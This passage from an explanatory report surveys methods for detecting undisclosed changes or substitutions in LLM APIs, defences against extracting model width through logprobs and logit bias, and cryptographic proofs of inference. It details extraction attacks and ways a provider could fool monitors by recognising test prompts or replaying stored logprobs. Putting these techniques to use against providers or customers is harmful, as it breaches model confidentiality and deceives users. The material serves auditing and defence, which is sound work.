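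A permutation test then shows whether chance alone could easily produce a statistic of 0.08. The customer shuffles all 20 answers into two random groups of ten, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the statistic for the real split into early and late answers should be similar to those for the random splits. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the service has probably changed.

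### How small a change it can detect

The researchers tested the method on 290 variants of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, making 58 variants of each model. They fine-tuned some variants on 1 to 512 examples, using either ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA. They deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They also ran two methods that need only text. One compares a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, model equality testing, compares whole replies.

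Each test's score is its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and model equality testing 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions.

Logprob tracking is the cheapest of the three methods. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that, at GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 for logprob tracking, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for model equality testing. These figures cover one round of queries an hour, but a full test uses 20 rounds, ten for each side of the comparison. Running a completely fresh test every hour would cost 20 times as much, or about $2.80, $6,600 and $2,900.

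Logprob tracking was also far more sensitive to some kinds of change. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required the loss of one in 16 and model equality testing required the loss of half.

All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them only about as far as one ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA's updates are smaller because it can change the weights in only a few directions. But they used a very low learning rate. Serious fine-tuning by a provider would usually move the weights much further, so the weakness matters most for light adjustments.

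### What 189 live endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and collected over 1.7 million responses. They needed a much stricter threshold than in the laboratory, because an hourly test at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's, and reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0.

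They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, whose users might expect the most stability.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
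| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The six companies that mainly host open-weight models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, and the other four had about 0.3. Because these rates are per endpoint, the difference is not due to open-weight models making up most of the sample.

OpenAI's result is unlikely to be luck, since at the average rate its endpoints would have had about six changes. But it does not show that OpenAI left its models unchanged. A statistic of 1.0 means that the listed tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely, and a light update to GPT-4.1 could easily stay below that. One of the changes on Azure affected GPT-4o, but the researchers found no change in a GPT-4o version on OpenAI's own service over the same months.

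Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real, or what they were. One, on Chutes, looks harmless, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the total probably counts them twice.

In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

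### Border inputs

Many services return no logprobs, so customers see only the token that the model picks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make that one token very informative by using border inputs, which are prompts where two or more possible next tokens are almost exactly tied.

How easily a customer can detect a small change from sampled tokens alone depends on the temperature, the number by which the model's logits are divided before the softmax. Suppose two tokens are tied, so the model picks each half the time, and an update raises one of their logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to 50.25–49.75, and a customer would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of 10, so the favoured token is picked 99.995% of the time and a few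 samples are enough to notice the change.

For two tokens, the strength of the signal is

p × (1 − p) × (δ / T)²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens, δ is the change in the gap between their logits, and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p × (1 − p) is always 1/4, so the signal grows without limit as T falls. If one token leads, p × (1 − p) shrinks towards zero faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal vanishes. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the same split occurs with any number of tokens. An ordinary prompt at temperature 0 is therefore a very poor detector of small changes, while a border input is an excellent one.

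Exact ties between logits are common in practice, partly because computers round numbers that would otherwise differ. The BF16 format, for example, rounds both 20.01 and 20.06 to 20. Small fluctuations in live services then tip the model towards one of the tied tokens.

To find border inputs, the customer sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Between 0.5% and 6% of prompts did so on the nine open models tested. The customer then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs, and later checks the service by collecting three new answers for each.

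Three answers from one prompt are weak evidence. If a tie between two tokens has broken, all three answers will be the same token, but this also happens a quarter of the time when the tokens are still tied. The test therefore averages the difference between the new and reference answers over the five prompts.

The border-input method detected slight changes to the nine models with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that price, the best other text-only method, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached an AUC of 0.61. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Logprob tracking still did a little better than border inputs. It costs $0.14 a year for one query an hour, while the $2.20 covers all 15 queries in each border-input check. Ten fresh logprob queries an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so doing without logprobs adds less than a dollar a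 year.

### Border inputs on live services

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints, and with 2,000 prompts, on 76%. The share rose to 78% when they included models that would answer only after some reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose weights are secret, had about 30 border inputs among 1,000 prompts.

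The researchers sampled only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, which left out the most expensive models. The method may be harder to use on leading models. It failed on two endpoints that hide the reasoning they do before answering, because the first token was not visible. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lets customers set the temperature only when reasoning is off, so they could not use the method to check the model with reasoning on, which is how many people use it.

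Chauvin and colleagues had earlier monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They reported a change if the average distance from the reference answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. This rule favours large changes, because even if every tie broke, so that the model gave the same one of the two tied tokens each time, the distance would be only about 0.5.

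Eight endpoints met the rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms the change at one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two more were endpoints for an older DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to a newer version on 23 January, so these companies may have done something similar. The causes of the other five are unknown.

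The Together AI case is the best evidence that such checks work on a live service. But the company had announced the change, so a customer who read the changelog could have learned of it without testing.

### Comparing whole replies

Both methods compare a service with its own past. If a model's weights are public, a customer can also compare the service with a copy they run themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this by collecting replies from both and checking whether they could come from the same source.

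Their test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two replies from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but a reply from the service and one from the reference copy match at only 15. The test adds the two within-source averages and subtracts twice the cross-source average, which gives 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. If the sources were the same, the result would be near zero. A permutation test then estimates how often chance would give a value that large.

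With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate across the changes the researchers tried, which included compressed weights and watermarks. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. To be fair to providers, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. They flagged eleven, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Each audit cost less than $1.

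A provider that fails may still be using the same model. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do, but they also seemed less varied, which a different sampling setting could explain. Passing doesn't rule out changes either, since Together AI passed every test although it disclosed that it compressed models. Liang co-founded Together AI, as disclosed in the paper, and the researchers did not share their results with the company before publication.

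Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had less success with the same test. On smaller models with weights compressed to 8 bits, it detected the compression less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Gao's group had found that the test detected 8-bit compression well, and the two results are hard to reconcile. A pass is therefore not reliable evidence that a small model is uncompressed.

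Other text-only checks did worse. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the replies of four models from those of their compressed versions, and the classifiers all scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because a provider can add a system prompt telling it to claim a different one. When asked for its size or number format, a model gave the right answer less than 5% of the time.

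### Resellers that may serve another model

Customers who cannot buy from OpenAI or Google directly often use resellers, which makes it easier for someone to substitute a different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs, used in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all.

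The main tool was LLMmap, which sends a set of prompts to a service and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. One reseller's GPT-4o mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It also scored far below the real GPT-4o mini on a mathematics test, so it is plausible that the reseller substituted a different model.

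The 45.83% is not a reliable estimate of fraud, though. In two of the 11 cases, LLMmap matched a cheap model to its larger, more expensive version (GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 mini to GPT-5). In two more, it matched Gemini 2.0 Flash to its successor. A reseller would have little reason to make these substitutions.

Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, but the resellers were probably not running it. On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3%.

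Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the claimed model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. Model equality testing had a similar false-alarm rate but missed 19% of substitutions. At these false-alarm rates, 11 false alarms out of 24 would be very unlikely. But the six endpoints did not include pairs like GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, so the error rate for such pairs could be higher.

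An endpoint can also pass an identity check and still give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched the real model in the check, yet it answered about 37% of questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off the model's reasoning to save money, but they could not confirm this.

### Change, identity and cause

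| Method | What the API must return | Yearly cost of hourly use | AUC on slightly altered models | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Top-k logprobs of one token | $0.14 for one query an hour | 0.915 | A change |
| Border inputs | One token at temperature 0 | $2.20 for 15 queries an hour | 0.9 | A change |
| Algebra questions | Short answers | $332 | 0.878 | A change in accuracy |
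| Model equality testing | Whole replies | $146 | 0.670 | A change, or a difference from the published weights |
| LLMmap | Whole replies | Not reported | Not measured | The most similar known model |

The 0.9 score for border inputs comes from a later benchmark with more models and smaller changes, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a customer can detect most changes without probabilities, for a dollar or two a year. Logprobs remain useful for the roughly one-fifth of endpoints where nobody has found a border input. Matching an output to a particular model's image, as in the previous section, requires thousands of logprobs.

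None of these methods reveals the cause of a change, because new weights, a new system prompt and a new kind of chip can all alter the same numbers. Chauvin and colleagues argue that customers should hear about systematic changes whatever the cause, since any of them can affect research and applications. They see cheap monitoring as a way to decide when a fuller investigation is worthwhile.

### Would the checks have caught the documented faults?

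Cheap monitoring works best when a change affects every request. The faults in Anthropic's service lasted for days or weeks but affected only some requests. Logprob tracking could not have caught them, because Claude's API returns no logprobs.

A monitor could have used border inputs on Claude, but it would probably have missed the misrouted requests. If the wrong servers always picked the same one of two tied tokens and received 16% of requests, the split would move from 50–50 to 58–42. Detecting that shift takes about 300 samples per prompt, and the monitoring study took three. The share reached 16% only in the worst hour. At the initial rate of 0.8%, detection would take more than 100,000 samples. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so a monitor that made few queries might never have reached a faulty one.

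The compiler bug is a better candidate, since a model that loses its most likely token gives a different answer at temperature 0. But the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, so a monitor would have seen it only some of the time. The changes to Claude Code and to Grok on X affected products built around a model, and a check on the API might have found nothing wrong. A customer would have to test the product itself to detect these changes.

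### Evading the checks

Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could try to mislead a monitor by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. As that share shrinks, the replies look more like the real model's and model equality testing loses power. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem for resellers with a benchmark of 16 models, in which the auditor must estimate the share of requests diverted.

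A provider could also recognise the test and answer it with the advertised model, while serving everyone else the cheaper one. It might look for known benchmark questions or close variants of them. A customer who sends "x" every hour would be easy to spot. Border inputs differ between models, so a provider could not simply keep a list of them, but it could treat all one-token prompts as suspicious.

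To hide an update, a provider could also store the old model's logprobs for "x" and keep returning them. Chauvin and colleagues think that storing answers to every prompt would take too much memory. A provider could still store answers to the shortest prompts, which would force monitors to use longer, more expensive ones. It would also have to imitate the usual fluctuations, since logprobs that suddenly stopped varying would look suspicious. The researchers expect that being caught doing this would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

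Providers can also make monitoring harder without deceiving anyone. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI introduced a minimum reply length of 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, but not on its own API. The minimum rules out one-token replies, though at the prices above it raises the yearly cost of logprob tracking only from $0.14 to about $1.70. Nothing indicates that OpenAI meant to stop monitoring.

A one-token check would also miss a provider that made its model end replies sooner to save computing power at busy times, because the first token would stay the same. Model equality testing is better suited to catching this because it compares whole replies. It also works with any prompts, so customers can test a service with the kind of requests they normally send, which a provider would find much harder to single out. It is too expensive for most customers to run hourly, but not for an occasional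 audit.

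## Which API settings protect the model while leaving users a check?

Logprob tracking needs far fewer logprobs than the 2024 extraction. To measure a width of 4,096, an outsider needs more than 4,096 logits for each of more than 4,096 prompts, or about 16.8 million values. A tracking test compares 20 answers with at most 20 logprobs each, or at most 400 values. The extraction also needs values for very improbable tokens, which an API normally shows only to customers who can raise them with logit bias, a setting that tracking doesn't need.

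A provider should be able to stop cheap extraction and still let customers notice changes to the model, but whether this works depends on the details of each setting.

### Why short lists do not reveal the width

An outsider can't make up for short lists by sending more prompts. Suppose someone collects the top 20 logprobs for each of a million prompts. Now take a made-up output layer with 20 columns, filled with random numbers. For each prompt, the 20 listed tokens correspond to 20 rows of this layer. This gives 20 equations in 20 unknowns, so some hidden vector of length 20 reproduces the listed values exactly.

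The listed values therefore fit a model of width 20 as well as one of width 4,096, however many lists are collected. The lists also show that every unlisted token scored lower, but this is much weaker information.

### Separating logit bias from logprobs

If an API accepts both settings in one query, customers lose nothing and every check described so far works, but extraction costs an attacker the least.

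If the API refuses queries that combine logit bias with probabilities, attackers can still use bias alone, but they pay about 15 times as much. Tracking works as before, but ordinary customers can no longer see the probabilities of replies they steer with logit bias. For example, a developer whose program sorts news articles might add 100 to the logits of "Sports" and "Business" so that the model has to choose one of them, and would want to know how close the choice was.

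Such customers lose less under OpenAI's variant, which accepts both settings but calculates the logprobs without the bias. A bias adds a known number to a logit, so the customer's program can work out its effect. If the reported probabilities are 0.41 for "Sports" and 0.38 for "Business", a model restricted to these two would choose "Sports" 52% of the time. The calculation fails only for tokens outside the top 20.

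Neither variant blocks the route through bias alone. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to use this route to recover the common level of the logits as well as the differences between them. Researchers had assumed that the route reveals only the differences, because the softmax hides the level. The method relies on the spacing of FP32 numbers, which doubles at every power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits just below 16 that differ by a single step. If the customer adds the same bias to both and pushes them past 16, where the steps are twice as wide, both may round to the same number, and the software's tie-breaking rule then decides which token comes out. The bias at which this happens shows how far the logits were from 16.

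Chen and Gong recover a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, if the server calculates in FP32 and the outsider knows the range in which the logits lie. Someone who already knows the differences between all the logits can then compute every logit. In a separate experiment, they extract the output layer of a small model from its output tokens alone, up to the usual multiplication by an unknown matrix.

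The logits' common level is probably worth little to a competitor, since it is one number per prompt, and customers lose nothing if it is hidden. The server can hide it by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the customer's bias, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attacker can still search for the differences between logits.

### One logprob or twenty

A provider could remove logit bias and return only the logprob of the token that the model picks. This would still leak the model's width, because NightVision collects the logprobs it needs by sampling, though at a much higher cost. Returning the top 20 logprobs would hardly help NightVision, since the list would contain much the same tokens every time.

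The leak comes from the logprobs of rare tokens. If an API returned the top 20 logprobs and none for a sampled token that ranked lower, NightVision would get only about 20 values per prompt, however often it sampled. It could only estimate the others by counting how often each token appeared, and for a token that appears 20 times in a million samples, the estimate would typically be off by about 22%. This is an inference from the method, since Ellis and colleagues assume an API that reports the logprob of every token it returns. If it is right, a provider can hide its model's width better by returning only the top 20 logprobs than by returning only the sampled token's logprob.

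Returning twenty logprobs is also better for customers than returning one, because logprob tracking uses all the listed tokens. With a single logprob, a customer could still send "x" at temperature 0 and track the top token, but would miss a change that only shifted probability among the other tokens.

A shorter list of logprobs protects training data, because logprobs can help an outsider recover text that the model saw in training. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measures this risk and treats an API that returns at most 20 probabilities per token as the realistic case. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that uses the probabilities to find points where several continuations are plausible, then follows those branches. As a defence, it considers raising the top token's reported logit so that the model looks certain, which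 leaves replies at temperature 0 unchanged. An attacker can get round this by sampling each position many times, but that costs much more.

That defence assumes that the provider can recognise attackers because many of their queries begin with the same text. But an honest customer who monitors the service with hourly queries also starts each one with the same text, and so might receive the altered numbers.

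### A list of banned tokens

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model may not produce. Customers could still block unwanted words, but could no longer make a token more likely or apply a mild penalty. The researchers say this would prevent their attack.

That is true only if the API calculates the logprobs before it applies the ban. If it calculates them afterwards, banning a token with probability p multiplies the probability of every other token by 1 / (1 − p). The customer asks for the top token's logprob without the ban (y) and with it (y′), and solves for p:

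p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

If a token has a probability of 0.01, banning it raises the top token's logprob by 0.01005. This is the attack with two bias values that Carlini and colleagues devised, except that the ban gives a stronger signal.

An API that lets customers bias many tokens in one query allows a faster and more precise attack. When the API returns the top 20 tokens, the customer leaves the first unbanned as a reference, bans the other 19, and reads the next 19. Repeating this takes about 216 queries per prompt for a model of width 4,096. The last query must ban more than 4,000 tokens, so a cap on the number of biased tokens prevents the attack. OpenAI's API had a cap of 300, which limits the customer to the top 320 tokens.

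### Limits on biased queries

The provider could also limit how many biased queries the API accepts for any one prompt. This could work because extraction needs at least as many values per prompt as the model's width. Carlini and colleagues propose that the provider pick a decoy width and allow a fifth as many queries, since each query returned up to five logprobs. A decoy width of 2,048 allows 409 queries, which yield up to 2,045 values. A model of width 4,096 would then look the same as any other model wider than 2,048.

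The limit would hide the decoy width or larger, not "or smaller" as they write. An outsider with 2,045 values per prompt would easily find ada's width of 1,024. The decoy width must therefore be smaller than the width of the provider's narrowest model. It must also be independent of the real width, or anyone could work out the real width from the limit.

Enforcing the limit is harder, because an attacker with three accounts has three times the allowance, and the distillers described earlier had thousands of accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to count queries for each prompt across all its customers, which Carlini and colleagues say can present significant privacy risks. For example, a customer who found the allowance for a prompt already used up would learn that someone else had sent it. The limit would also stop a legitimate program that sends one fixed prompt with a bias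 thousands of times a day.

The limit would leave tracking alone but end the image check, which needs just as many values.

The same researchers mention looking for suspicious patterns of queries instead. They add that attackers have often evaded such detectors.

### Noise and rounding

Random noise pushes a model's outputs slightly out of its subspace, but it hides the width only if it is large enough to obscure the smallest of the real singular values. In a preliminary experiment, Carlini and colleagues added noise to the logits they had recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, using the same noise whenever a prompt was repeated, and extracted the output layer again. They measured the error in the extracted weights at different noise levels but not the effect on the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a protective level of noise would degrade them.

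Their other test, compressing LLaMA-7B to 8 and 4 bits per weight, is weak evidence about noise. Rounding the output layer's weights doesn't change its number of columns, so the low-rank constraint still holds.

They did not test another measure, rounding the reported logprobs. Rounding to two decimals would hardly affect tracking on live services, where Chauvin's group ignored any shift below 1.0. But it would not hinder a search that uses logit bias and the chosen tokens. To stop that search, the noise has to affect which tokens the model chooses, and so the quality of its text.

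Several simple kinds of noise fail, as Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, explain:

- Adding the same noise to every output only shifts the subspace.
- Fresh noise on every query averages out if the attacker repeats the query, and in their tests about 40 repeats were enough. It also makes replies impossible to reproduce.
- Noise sorted to match the model's ranking of the tokens fails in a stranger way. On Mistral-7B, an open model, the sorted noise revealed the width by itself, without the logits. This fits the later finding that a model's token rankings are a signature.
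- Multiplying the logits by a random factor between 1 and 11 badly damaged the text and still left the width visible. If one factor applies to a whole list, as the description suggests, this had to happen, because stretching a list does not move it out of the subspace.

Boyle and colleagues' own scheme derives the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key. The same hidden vector always produces the same noise, so averaging repeated queries does not remove it, and different prompts produce noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the server applies log(1 + exp(z)) to each logit, which preserves the order of the tokens and makes the noise less likely to change it. Boyle and colleagues report that, with Gaussian noise, the scheme withstood every attack they considered while output quality stayed high.

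Generating the noise with a keyed function of the hidden vector may work less well on a live service. Chauvin and colleagues found that logits fluctuate slightly between identical requests, and hidden vectors presumably do too. Even a tiny change in the input completely changes the output of such a function, so a repeated prompt would get fresh noise, which the attacker could again average out. Rounding the hidden vector first would not help much, because among its thousands of entries, a few would nearly always be close enough to a rounding boundary to round differently from one request to the next.

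### A decoy width

Carlini and colleagues also describe how to make a trained model look wider than it is. The provider adds columns to the output layer at right angles to the existing ones, with weights too small to affect the answers noticeably but large enough to show up among the singular values. The server appends a random number to the hidden vector for each new column. With 256 extra columns, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

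This needs no new training and makes the output layer a third larger. The random numbers should stay the same when a customer repeats a prompt, or an attacker could average them away. The trick can only add dimensions, so the measured width is still an upper limit on the real width.

Decoys and noise also mislead honest auditors. A researcher who estimated the size of the altered GPT-2 Small from its width would get a figure about 78% too high. Keyed noise moves every output outside the model's image, so an honest host of an open model would fail the image check, and a dishonest host could blame the noise for failing it. A customer who tracks logprobs could not tell a change of key from a change of model.

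A decoy width still leaves users one check. The widened output layer confines the outputs to a fixed subspace, so a customer who could recover that subspace would notice if the layer changed.

### Removing the low-rank constraint

The leak disappears if the output layer has no bottleneck. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the layer in two, with a non-linear function in between and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the second layer would need more than 10 billion weights, probably more than all the active parameters of gpt-3.5-turbo.

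A shorter vector between the two layers would need fewer weights and still hide the model's real width. With 8,192 entries, the second layer would have about 820 million weights, and an outsider would measure a width of 8,192. The model would still have an image, though a larger one.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest instead using models with small vocabularies, such as ByT5 and MambaByte, which read and write text byte by byte. A byte has only 256 possible values, far fewer than the width of a typical model, so the outputs fill the whole space and there is nothing to extract. This is the most expensive defence they consider because the provider has to train a new model, although they expect it to solve other problems caused by large vocabularies. A byte-level model also needs more steps to generate the same text. It would no longer have an image signature, but tracking would still work.

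### What removing logprobs would add

If a provider removes logprobs but keeps logit bias, extracting the model's width costs the same as when the provider offers both settings but doesn't allow them together. Customers lose their confidence scores and have to monitor the service with border inputs, if they can find any.

Removing logit bias as well closes this route, but most of the protection then comes from removing the bias. Compared with an API that returns only the top 20 unbiased logprobs, one that returns no logprobs also hides the number format, makes it harder to extract training data and hidden prompts, and hides the model's alternative tokens from distillers. These benefits are useful, but all the distillation campaigns described earlier relied on text.

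A provider that wants to hide its model's width and still let customers track changes to the model could return logprobs for only the top 20 tokens, computed without logit bias. It could also let customers ban a limited number of tokens, as long as the bans don't affect the reported logprobs. No study has tested this combination.

Preventing users from measuring a model's width would sacrifice the image signature, because anyone who collects the model's image also learns its width, unless the apparent width is false. Customers would also lose a sampling method, mentioned by Finlayson and colleagues, that uses the image to avoid one type of error.

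### The settings compared

The table's costs come from Carlini and colleagues unless the cell names another source. Logprob tracking comes from Chauvin and colleagues, the image check from Finlayson and colleagues, and border inputs from the 2026 follow-up by Chauvin's group. Conclusions marked "inferred" are drawn from the mechanisms above, but no source states or tests them.

| Setting | What it hides | Cost of extraction | Checks that survive | What ordinary users lose |
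|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs and logit bias in one query | Nothing lasting | 0.25 queries per logit | All | Nothing |
| Either, but not both | Logprobs of boosted tokens | 3.7 queries per logit | Tracking, border inputs; image check at about 15 times the price (inferred) | Probabilities of steered replies (inferred) |
| Both, with top-20 logprobs calculated without the bias | Logprobs of boosted tokens | 3.7 queries per logit | Same as above (inferred) | Steered probabilities outside the top 20 (inferred) |
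| One logprob per picked token, no bias | The alternatives | 12 to 190 times the older attack, Ellis and colleagues | Weaker tracking (inferred), border inputs | Second choices, logit bias |
| Top 20 only, nothing for lower-ranked tokens, no bias | The width (inferred) | No known method (inferred) | Tracking, border inputs | Logit bias |
| Banned tokens, logprobs calculated after the ban | Little (inferred) | About 1 query per logit, or fewer with a long list (inferred) | Tracking, border inputs | Boosting and mild penalties |
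| Banned tokens, logprobs calculated before the ban | Full outputs (inferred) | No known method (inferred) | Tracking, border inputs | Boosting and mild penalties |
| Limit on biased queries per prompt | Widths above the limit (inferred) | A few extra accounts, unless the provider pools its counts (inferred) | Tracking, border inputs | Heavy use of bias on one prompt (inferred), some privacy |
| Fresh noise | The width, at first | About 40 repeats of each query, Boyle and colleagues | Less precise tracking (inferred) | Reproducible replies, Boyle and colleagues |
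| Keyed noise | The width | No successful attack, Boyle and colleagues; averaging may work on live services (inferred) | Less precise tracking (inferred) | Some quality (inferred) |
| Decoy width | The real width | Not reported | Tracking; image check against the service's own past, if bias is available (inferred) | Almost nothing |
| Byte-level model | The width, Finlayson and colleagues | Extraction impossible, Finlayson and colleagues | Tracking (inferred) | Speed (inferred) |
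| No logprobs, bias kept | Probabilities | 3.7 queries per logit | Border inputs | Confidence scores |
| No logprobs, no bias | Probabilities and full outputs | No known method, Finlayson and colleagues | Border inputs | Confidence scores, logit bias |

The restrictive rows make sense only for models whose width is secret. They do not suit companies that host open models, and most of the suspected changes described earlier took place at such companies. If a host of open models offered both settings together, customers could check a single output against the published weights. The host's main reason to hesitate would be that full outputs make it easier to recover the hidden prompts of businesses that build on its service.

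## Can a provider show which model it runs without exposing more output?

The checks described so far all use what an API already returns to its customers. A provider could instead produce evidence specifically for verification. It could prove mathematically that a particular model computed a reply, keep short records of the model's internal activations, or use chips that report which software they have loaded. These methods differ greatly in cost and in who can check the evidence.

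### How a proof of inference works

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each reply. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) gives a step-by-step explanation of a similar system for open models.

In Sable, the provider first replaces the model's usual floating-point arithmetic, which can give slightly different results for identical requests, with whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Each prompt then has only one correct result. This includes the random choice of tokens, which depends on a number that the customer supplies.

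Next, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing blocks of encoded weights, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one short value remains. Changing any weight changes this value, and the provider can later reveal one block and use a few hashes to show that it belongs to the tree. For each reply, the provider also commits to the intermediate values of the computation.

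The provider then has to prove that these values follow from the weights and the prompt. Repeating the computation would take the verifier as long as running the model, so Sable turns the computation into claims about very long sums and checks those with the sumcheck protocol. For an example with only four terms, let g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, and suppose the provider claims that the four values of g with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11.

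1. The provider adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11 (2 + 9). It then picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 37.
2. The provider sends g(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. The verifier checks that 11 + 26 = 37 and picks a random y, say 4, for which the formula gives 71.
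3. The verifier calculates g(5, 4) itself and gets 1 + 10 + 60 = 71.

If the provider had claimed 12, it would have needed a false formula in the first step, such as 2 + 8x. At x = 5 this gives 42, which the provider would have to defend with another false formula. The last step exposes the lie unless one of the random numbers is a point where a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each false formula has at most one such point among the about 2^124 possibilities Sable draws from.

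Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. At the end the verifier needs a single value of g, which the provider supplies with a proof that the value matches the commitments. The provider can do this without a verifier present by taking the random numbers from a hash of its own messages so far.

Unlike Sable, a zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve also masks the values the provider reveals, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights.

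### What the proofs cost

Anyone with the published commitment can check a proof on an ordinary processor, without the weights. The provider does nearly all the computation. According to Solberg, the 2024 system zkLLM took just under fifteen minutes to prove one inference of a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems handle much larger models.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
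|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Not reported | Not reported |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core |

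The zkLLM figures come from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports the VerInf figure, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the FlashProve figures. FlashProve takes nearly four minutes to prove a batch of 24 requests, so its nine seconds is an average per request. Llama 4 Maverick is also a mixture of experts, and it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

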